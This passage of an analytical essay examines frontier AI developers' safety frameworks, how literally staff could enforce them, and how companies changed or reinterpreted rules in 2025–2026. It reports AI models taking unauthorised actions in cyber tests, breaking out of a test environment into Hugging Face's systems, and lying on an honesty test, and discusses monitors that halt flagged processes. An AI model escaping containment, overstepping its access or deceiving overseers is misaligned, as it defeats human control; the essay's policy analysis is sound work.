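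The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership, and OpenAI (2025) described it as overseeing major model releases. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, but a release does not need the committee's approval to go ahead.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind bases its framework on capability thresholds it calls Critical Capability Levels. Since April 2026, the framework has also included a lower set called Tracked Capability Levels. The company lists four versions since May 2024, the latest being 3.1.

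The one clear requirement in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is that the company assess a new frontier model against the framework's levels before its first external deployment. A footnote exempts low-risk deployments, such as release to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Later versions of the same model face a weaker requirement. Google must reassess them only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and the company also believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model safe enough. Deep Think's score on one reasoning test more than doubled with its February 2026 update. Under the April text, a tester could cite that score as evidence of the first condition, but it would not prove the second, which depends on what Google believes. The framework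 does provide for a routine check for material changes when a round of post-training ends, though only on "various checkpoints".

Google also sets alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches one, the company analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. If it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. There can be good reasons for this, such as a threshold that gives warning too early. For staff working to rule, however, it means management can respond to an alert by moving the threshold without breaking the framework.

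When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, staff prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. Google must then "assess" that its protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It may consider whether equally capable models with few protections are already public, in which case its own deployment probably adds little risk. On security, it can meet the recommended level or decide that another level is adequate. Google DeepMind says its assessments are often partly subjective, and it wants protections to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". These clauses would allow almost any decision that a manager could defend.

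According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, the rule requires a designated internal governance body to approve the safety case before broad deployment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update in the newsletter Frontier Risk, criticises the new governance section as thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

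### Which clauses could a literal reader use?

| Company | Clause | Kind | What a literal reader could insist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | Deadline, duty to publish | The date and every listed item, though no launch waits for them |
| Anthropic | Analysis of a significantly more capable model when it goes public | Release gate, judgment | A published analysis by launch day, if the company agrees that the model qualifies |
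| Anthropic | Delay that depends on competitors | Judgment | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI | Automated tests and a Capabilities Report before deployment | Release gate | The whole suite, and a report to the SAG |
| OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards at the High threshold | Release gate, judgment | Every part of the Safeguards Report, but not the verdict |
| OpenAI | Halt at the Critical threshold | Gate on development, judgment | A written standard before work continues |
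| OpenAI | Six-monthly decision on updating a model's safety report | Deadline | A decision, and a valid reason for skipping an update |
| Google DeepMind | Assessment before a new model's first external deployment | Release gate | The assessment, unless the deployment is low-risk |
| Google DeepMind | New assessment of a later version | Judgment | The routine check for material changes |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case at a critical level | Release gate, judgment | A documented case, but not its rejection |

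For a new flagship model, the requirements most useful to staff working to rule are OpenAI's test suite and Google DeepMind's first assessment. Each is a definite task tied to a launch, and it applies without anyone first having to decide that the model is unusually dangerous. But neither framework lists the tests or sets how many attempts a tester must make. If the company trims the suite to fit into two days, staff who run all of it will need only two days.

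Of the three policies, Anthropic's has the most detail about reporting but is the least useful for delaying a particular release. A thinner framework with optional procedures, such as xAI's, is even less useful to staff who follow it literally.

### Who produces the evidence and who approves it?

The tester described at the beginning has a manager who wants a new version of a model signed off on Friday. At OpenAI, the tester could ask for the full suite of tests if the version counts as a covered deployment. New frontier models for external release always count, but an incremental update counts only if its capabilities have jumped unexpectedly, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. At Google DeepMind, the tester would have to show a material improvement and then persuade the company that it matters. At Anthropic, the policy might require no new tests, and the decision would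 be up to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the published text, the tester's refusal to sign does not decide the matter at any of the three companies.

The companies surely have internal procedures that go further. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before the company starts using a model internally. Employees could also work to those rules, which may contain more definite tasks than the public frameworks. But an employer who ignores an internal checklist faces less embarrassment, because outsiders don't know what was on it.

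Safety staff do control the content of the evidence. At Anthropic, employees' criticism of a draft Risk Report goes with the report to the chief executive and the RSO, then to the Board and the Trust. At least 200 employees see the final version without redactions. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments, but not whether its decisions were good. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. A tester who writes "we did not finish this test" in a report may not stop the launch, but several people with more power will be able to read it. These arrangements support the exposure claim considerably better than the delay claim.

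Safety staff's control over the evidence is not secure either, because the people who approve releases also decide who works on the tests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, the Preparedness Framework does not prevent such a reorganisation, because it assigns duties to the SAG and to leadership but lets leadership decide who does the work. AI can also take over some of the reviewing. Anthropic's August report includes a review, written by the company's own model, Claude, of its misalignment assessment.

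Staff who think management has misread a framework can report it. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports through its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and updates the Board on them every quarter. OpenAI has a similar channel. Both companies promise to investigate, but under either framework, a release can go ahead in the meantime.

At Anthropic, at least, changing a rule takes more people than interpreting one. The RSO can make a judgment call alone, perhaps the same day. To change the text, the chief executive and the RSO must propose an amendment, the Board must approve it after consulting the Trust, and the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. This process partly protects clauses that leave no room for interpretation, such as the six-month limit on Risk Reports.

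OpenAI's procedure is lighter. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides, as it does with releases. The legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the board's safety committee and the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee material ones. OpenAI must publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them. Only certain people may propose an update, including the SAG, the head of preparedness and several executives, so a tester who finds a rule unworkable has to persuade one of them.

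## How long could literal compliance delay a release?

The frameworks list the steps before a release but give few durations, so any estimate of the delay must use invented figures. Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. Testers take 10 working days to evaluate it for dangerous abilities, while another team spends 8 days trying to break its safeguards. Safety staff then take 5 days to write the report, and their colleagues take 3 to review it. An executive approves the release the next day, which is day 19.

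If the staff follow every rule literally, the testers repeat evaluations whose results they would normally carry over from an earlier version, which takes 6 more days. The staff who write the report also answer every internal comment in writing, which takes 4 more days.

| Step (invented example) | Usual timetable | Literal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Days 1–10 | Days 1–16 |
| Safeguard tests, in parallel | Days 1–8 | Days 1–8 |
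| Report | Days 11–15 | Days 17–21 |
| Review | Days 16–18 | Days 22–24 |
| Written replies to comments | None | Days 25–28 |
| Approval and release | Day 19 | Day 29 |

The model comes out 10 working days, or two weeks, late. The delay depends entirely on the guesses of 6 and 4.

### Which extra work causes delay?

Both of these tasks are on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, so each extra day they take delays the release by a day. The safeguard tests are not normally on it. They end on day 8, but the report can't start until the evaluations end on day 10, so the safeguard team has two days of slack. If that team alone worked to rule and took 6 extra days, it would finish on day 14 and the model would be 4 days late. If the evaluators were also repeating their tests, the slack would grow to 8 days, and the safeguard team's 6 extra days would add nothing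 to the delay the evaluators caused.

Extra work on a periodic report outside the release path, such as Anthropic's Risk Report, adds no delay. METR published its review of part of the August report on 5 November. By then Anthropic had released version 5.1 of its strongest model, which it offers as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version is dated 1 September. If METR had taken another month, the release date would have been the same.

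An executive with the authority to waive the remaining steps can also cancel the delay. On day 19 of the literal timetable, the testers have finished their repeats and the authors are three days into the report. If the executive makes the release decision then, using the evidence already available, the model comes out on its original date. Waiving only the written replies on day 19 still leaves the model 6 days late, because the repeated evaluations have already taken that time. To avoid those 6 days without cutting the report or the review, the executive has to cancel the repeats by day 10, before they begin. A manager who knows the usual timetable would probably notice the difference by then.

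### How long do real tests take?

Published dates give only a rough idea of timing. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release to see how far it could automate AI research. METR's observations date from 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November, 33 working days later. That interval alone is longer than the whole literal timetable in the example.

This suggests that METR's evaluation had plenty of slack, since METR could have spent another two weeks on it without necessarily holding up the launch. It doesn't show how long the tests took, because METR had examined an early snapshot and Anthropic's own staff presumably still had work to do on the model. A tester who wanted to put the evaluation back on the critical path could ask to repeat it on the final version, if the company's procedures supported that demand. The final version exists only shortly before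 a launch, so repeating tests on it leaves much less slack.

The gaps between versions also limit how long the release process can be. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and the system card for 5.1 followed 12 weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared just under 10 weeks after that. The invented timetable of 19 working days would fit into either gap. Adding 10 working days would take up about a fifth of the shorter gap, which would matter commercially but would not make a version obsolete before it came out.

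Staff could also slow an outside evaluation by taking great care over every answer they give. METR, for example, had access to Mythos 5.2 through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, but it also relied on a questionnaire that Anthropic answered and an interview with a researcher. Here too, starting early would make up for much of the lost time.

### How much of the work still needs people?

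Withholding work delays a release only if the company can't get that work done another way. Anthropic has an in-house automated system that finds jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company compared it with the bug bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September 2026, and the system matched or beat the hundreds of people who took part. The comparison covered only the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, so it doesn't follow that AI can replace testers in every area. But trying to break safeguards is skilled work that staff might have expected to keep.

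Suppose AI agents halve all testing times in the invented timetable. The evaluations then last 5 days, the safeguard tests 4 and the repeats 3. The model normally comes out on day 14 and, under literal compliance, on day 21. The delay falls from 10 days to 7, and more than half of that comes from the written replies. If AI also drafts the replies and cuts that step to a day, the delay falls to 4 days. Automation thus shifts most of the staff's influence to the reading, writing and judging that follow the tests. It could also make a full round of tests so quick that nobody would want to skip one, and staff would then add no delay by insisting on it.

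Management can also assign more people. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in November the company was moving more than 100 further employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company did this to improve safety, and nothing suggests it was preparing for industrial action. Still, a manager who could call on those people to repeat evaluations would finish the 6 extra days of work sooner. But some of them might join the campaign instead, and newcomers need time to learn the work.

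Management could also turn to outside evaluators for some of the evidence that staff were slow to produce, but the evaluators might publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company keeps some control over what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

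One form of automation gives staff more power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that halts a flagged process unless safety and research teams can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The process stops without their confirmation, whereas at a release gate an executive can go ahead while a tester is still hesitating.

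Suppose, again with invented figures, that a training run sets off five alerts in a week and staff investigate each for a full eight hours. The run would stop half an hour into each investigation and stand idle for 37.5 hours in total, more than a fifth of the week. The staff would have broken no rule, and a manager would find it awkward to hurry them because a wrong answer could let a model attack somebody's computers. The actual effect might be much smaller, because an alert may stop only one process within a run, OpenAI uses automated investigators for part of the work, and the company can change the time limit. The rule also affects training and internal use more directly than release.

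### What held models back in 2026?

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic held back several models or training runs during the year. None of these decisions is known to have resulted from staff withholding work.

Anthropic at first gave its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations that defend important systems. Ordinary users waited until 9 June, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a version with additional safeguards. The version with lighter safeguards remains restricted, and organisations still had to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic chose to delay wider access, and its policy probably did not require it to, because in February the company had dropped its pledge to stop training at a fixed threshold, as Semafor reported, and the newer text allows more flexible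 responses.

That wait ended when Anthropic, which wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", launched it with deliberately oversensitive safeguards. They sometimes caught harmless requests, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In September Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 while it kept improving its classifiers. Insisting on better safeguards may therefore not delay a release. If a safeguard team reports that its filter cannot yet tell a dangerous question from an innocent one, the executive can block both and launch a more restricted model on time.

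OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. It announced the pause on 18 August and said it would use the time to strengthen its safeguards and prepare a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Of the year's pauses, this one came closest to a pause that a framework required, because OpenAI's framework prescribes a halt at the Critical threshold. But the company announced the pause two weeks before it confirmed that Astra had reached that threshold, so a tester could not have cited a confirmed Critical finding to demand it. OpenAI gave no date for restarting the run.

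The company also accepted continuous monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% more computing power than the monitored work alone. If it had no spare hardware, a training run that used to take 50 days would take 60. That delay is about as long as the one in the invented timetable, and it would recur with every monitored run.

Anthropic paused some of its work during the summer after its models took unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests. The company had resumed most of that work under new safeguards by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

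On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced three further measures, which some news coverage conflated. Amodei (2026) described the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

The six-week figure refers to a delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start for its next frontier model from November to January, while the models already on sale stayed available. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said that no security incident prompted the decision. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

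Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Amodei tied the end of the pause to better classifiers rather than a date. The same weakness in its classifiers had led Anthropic to launch Fable 5 with oversensitive filters in June. The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while staff continued testing it and strengthened their monitoring.

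### Did Anthropic's policy trigger the November pause?

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The news site Techkoll summarised the report in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) and connected it with the November amendment to the company's prospectus, in which Anthropic declared that the threshold for automated research had been met.

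The filing supports the report, but the word "activated" could mislead. As Zinner notes, Anthropic said in the same amendment that it was still "evaluating the implications", and meeting the threshold does not oblige it to pause a release. The Financial Times therefore appears to be right that part of the policy had come into effect, and this may have influenced the decisions that Amodei announced on 30 November. But the policy's text did not require those decisions, and Amodei presented them as voluntary.

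The six-week delay was also somewhat surprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the original October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow its development unless the rest of the industry did too. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

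It is less certain whether leadership would order a delay that clearly hurt the business. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. November's announcement did not test this, because Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the market's opening that morning.

### Staff delays and leadership delays

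Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving later ones. The staff in the invented example cause a delay of the same length by repeating evaluations and answering every comment. During Anthropic's wait, testers could run extra evaluations without delaying the research further.

Staff acting alone could plausibly delay a release by a few days to two or three weeks, if management let them finish the extra work. The pretraining delay that Amodei announced is at least three times as long as the two weeks in the example. To match it, staff would have to delay three releases in a row by two weeks each. Anthropic released three versions of its strongest model between 9 June and 9 November, and at that pace the campaign would last about five months. The delays would add up to six weeks only if each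 version had to wait for the one before it, and an executive could cancel any of these delays by deciding on the evidence already available.

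## What do companies do when a safety rule proves hard to follow?

Even if an executive cancels the delay, a work-to-rule might expose a rule that nobody can keep in practice. Suppose the tester in the Friday case quotes the framework and insists on the full week of tests. The company can then change its practice, perhaps by starting the tests a week earlier. It can change the rule so that a new version needs only a partial round. Or it can reinterpret the rule and decide that this version is not materially better than the last and so doesn't need a full round.

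AI developers have done all of these since 2023, though as far as anyone knows, staff working to rule was not the reason. The pressure came from the companies' own reviews, outside critics and events. The cases show how a developer reacts when someone compares its conduct with its written rules, but not how it would treat employees who did so to win a concession.

### Changing the rule

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It listed four places where it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the policy's requirements, and said each had posed minimal risk.

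Anthropic's policy called for a round of evaluations every three months, and the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic said its teams had used the extra time to improve their elicitation. It then clarified how to count the interval, which had been ambiguous, and extended it to six months to avoid rushed tests. An overrun of about 3% led to a rule that requires half as many rounds. If the company's account is right, the delay exposed a real flaw in the rule, because meeting the deadline would have made the tests worse. But a four-month interval would have allowed for a delay ten times as long, so the late round alone hardly justifies extending the interval to six months.

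Another shortfall concerned a safety margin. Evaluations were supposed to give warning while a model was still roughly a sixfold increase in scale away from the dangerous level. In one domain, nobody had designed the evaluations to establish that buffer, and Anthropic's techniques could not predict it with confidence anyway, so no amount of diligence would have satisfied the rule. Staff relied on observation and rough predictions, and the company amended the policy to note the problem.

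Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts at a task or having the model write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic kept the requirement and began tracking the gaps. A tester who had insisted on these techniques at the time would have been asking for ordinary, feasible work, and following the rule literally would have revealed a shortcut in the testing rather than a flaw in the rule.

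The remaining item involved ambiguous wording. Anthropic had replaced some placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with ones it considered better, and one passage could be read as requiring it to update the policy as well. The company rewrote the passage. It concluded from the whole exercise that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

The next loosening came just before Anthropic began applying a stricter standard. The company's policy then grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required the third level, ASL-3, for models above certain thresholds. ASL-3 covers both misuse and the theft of model weights. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote on which potential thieves the security standard covered. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded insiders who were either sophisticated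 or state-compromised. Anthropic therefore no longer had to show that its defences would stop a skilled employee acting alone. It called the revision minor and activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, has acknowledged that staff disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some believed it required protection even against technically skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. In April 2025 an employee could have argued for that reading with some support from the text, but the amended text contradicted it.

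### Giving up the promise to pause

Anthropic had also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy's current promises to delay are much narrower and depend on what competitors do.

The old commitment had never been absolute. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a catastrophe. The second version required only that another developer be about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

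Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". The company could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

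Karnofsky's defence goes further, because he thinks the old rules did harm even before anyone had to obey them. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop while competitors carried on. Model Republic quotes his description of "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He felt that pressure but does not believe it led the company to make unreasonable calls. He also argues that safety staff do much of the work a framework creates, so a badly chosen rule takes them away from more useful tasks. When a rule seems unreasonable to the people who carry it out, they start aiming for its letter instead of its purpose. He would prefer ambitious but achievable goals, with embarrassment and poor performance reviews as the penalty for missing them.

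On this view, literal compliance partly results from bad rules, and a work-to-rule would take up safety staff's time with whatever the rules happen to require. That is a fair warning about rules like the sixfold buffer, but it applies less to rules that staff skip because of a launch date.

Events in 2026 give some support to the argument about incentives. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Crossing it would have required an "affirmative case", a document arguing how the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment to produce an affirmative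 case. When the company announced in November that it had met the higher threshold, the new rules did not oblige it to pause. Companies may well be more candid when an admission has fewer consequences for them, though a sceptic could answer that this announcement had fewer consequences because it meant less.

While the disputed rule was still in place, Anthropic did much of the work it would have required, without conceding that the rule applied. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 along with its determination.

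Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to approve of it cautiously. They think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other developers will copy the loosening without the new reports. But they doubt that the company would have paused. In their view, it could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or left it in place and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much its own models added to the danger. They prefer that it dropped the commitment openly. They also suggest firm commitments that Anthropic could still keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

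"Impractical" describes two different problems here. Nobody knew how to establish the sixfold buffer, whereas any company can pause. Anthropic objected to pausing because of the competitive disadvantage. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Reading a rule strictly can show that a task is impossible or that keeping a promise would put the company at a disadvantage. In the second case, staff who had insisted on a strict reading would still have had to persuade the company that the promise was worth keeping.

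Later amendments did not all favour management:

| Version | In effect from | Main changes | Effect on the company's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Evaluations every six months instead of three; note on the sixfold buffer | Looser on both points |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | More detailed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser |
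| 3.0 | February 2026 | Commitment to pause dropped; Risk Reports and Roadmap introduced | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated explicitly | Clearer |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons revised; rules on updates about single models refined | Mixed |

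Readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to the abilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers. Within six weeks of publishing version 3.0, Anthropic released version 3.1, which kept the rule and specified that it meant the abilities of AI systems. This was a small success for close reading, and nobody had to stop work to achieve it.

### Reinterpreting the rule

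In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold, but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks safety commitments, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or evades their control.

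OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous". It said that a model needed these safeguards only if it combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

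In the table in OpenAI's framework, the safeguards listed for High cybersecurity include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the next column, which describes the risk. OpenAI's reading therefore has some support in the text, but the critics' reading fits the requirement itself better. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity, and neither did Mowshowitz or Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher.

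A literal reading favours OpenAI on some points. The clause applies to large-scale use inside the company, so a public launch would not in itself have breached it. OpenAI could also have accepted that the rule applied and still relied on the model's lack of autonomy, because an appendix lists that as one way to show protection against a misaligned model. It would then have had to set out the evidence in a Safeguards Report, which safety staff could reasonably have insisted on. Instead, the company explained its interpretation in the system card and left the framework unchanged.

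In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several outsiders thought this met the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*) that a plain reading of the threshold supported this view. But he said this was open to dispute, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

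That doubt affects only half of the definition, because a model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, however severe the flaws it exploits. It is again a matter of judgement whether Hugging Face was such a target and whether the attack was novel. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. When it designated Astra as its first Critical model in September, OpenAI added that Astra had played no part in the breach, which implies that it had never classified the models responsible as Critical.

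Google's dispute over Deep Think was also about what a rule applied to. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Model Republic infers from this that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model, not the older one Google had named. The inference is based on timing and may be wrong. If it is right, customers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor, and the argument over what counts as a "material increase in performance" was irrelevant.

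Even when a safety rule sets a numerical limit, the company can still decide which models the limit covers. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Reinterpreting a rule is easier for a company than the alternatives. It requires no amendment or board vote, it leaves no entry in a change log, and the company can still quote the strict wording in public. Model Republic notes that no independent body can settle the meaning before a model ships. A tester inside the company who takes the stricter view faces the same difficulty, since the people who want the release can usually decide what the rule means.

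### Changing the practice

Sometimes a rule does make a company do the work needed to comply. The best example is the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. To meet the standard, the company built classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers and block help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that its policy forced this effort and that it implemented the standard at reasonable cost.

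Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved such resistance to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Building a good classifier was only part of the task. Engineers had to fit it into the company's products and keep it cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, and firms that sold the model on their own platforms had to run it too. People in many departments had other priorities, and a published commitment backed by the leadership gave them a common reason to do this work first.

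This testimony comes from people with an interest in the policy's reputation, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Still, the testimony is specific, and Karnofsky acknowledges points that weaken his case. He is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort, and he worries that the security half of the standard led the company to focus on protecting model weights and underinvest in duller measures that would have made it safer in general.

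OpenAI's handling of Astra is a more recent case, with more than one cause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. From then on it monitored every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only in training and evaluations. By 18 August a significant number of projects involving the model were still waiting to meet a stricter security standard, and OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September and released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

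The breach of Hugging Face would have forced some of this work even without a framework. But the extra monitoring took effect when OpenAI made its finding about the threshold, which suggests the threshold mattered. OpenAI also followed an easily overlooked clause under which it starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. A tester could cite that clause well before a launch, while there is still time to do the work.

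### Rules that allow for their own loosening

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, then judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

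Critics saw this as an invitation to a race to the bottom. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The clause weakens the position of staff who insist on a safeguard, since management can point to a competitor that does without it. But its conditions are fairly definite, and staff could hold the company to those too. To cite a rival, a manager would need evidence about the rival's safeguards and a public statement, both of which take time and attract attention. None of the disputes described above depended on this clause. OpenAI argued that its rules did not apply, which required no such statement.

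The 2025 version was itself a substantial revision of the first, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dates to 18 December 2023. In the first version, OpenAI committed not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The 2025 version permitted the release of High-capability models with sufficient safeguards, removed mass persuasion from the list of tracked dangers and gave safety drills a lower priority.

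In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing document dated back to 2023 and that models were now reaching critical thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. The company said that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. OpenAI had written in the existing framework that it expected to update the text again before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

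OpenAI seems to want its new framework to be stricter in at least one respect. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The company was then still working on a framework to codify its practices. If it adopts that rule, safety staff would have a definite task to complete before training, which the current framework mostly lacks. In this case the old rules proved too limited for the models they covered, and the company responded by adding to them.

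### Does exposing a strict rule get it removed?

Staff who show that a rule is hard to follow may end up helping management get rid of it. Anthropic, for example, doubled the interval between evaluations after missing a deadline by three days, narrowed its security standard the month it took effect, and, before reaching the levels at which a pause looked likely, gave up its commitment to pause. Two critics of such policies, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard the policies once they became inconvenient.

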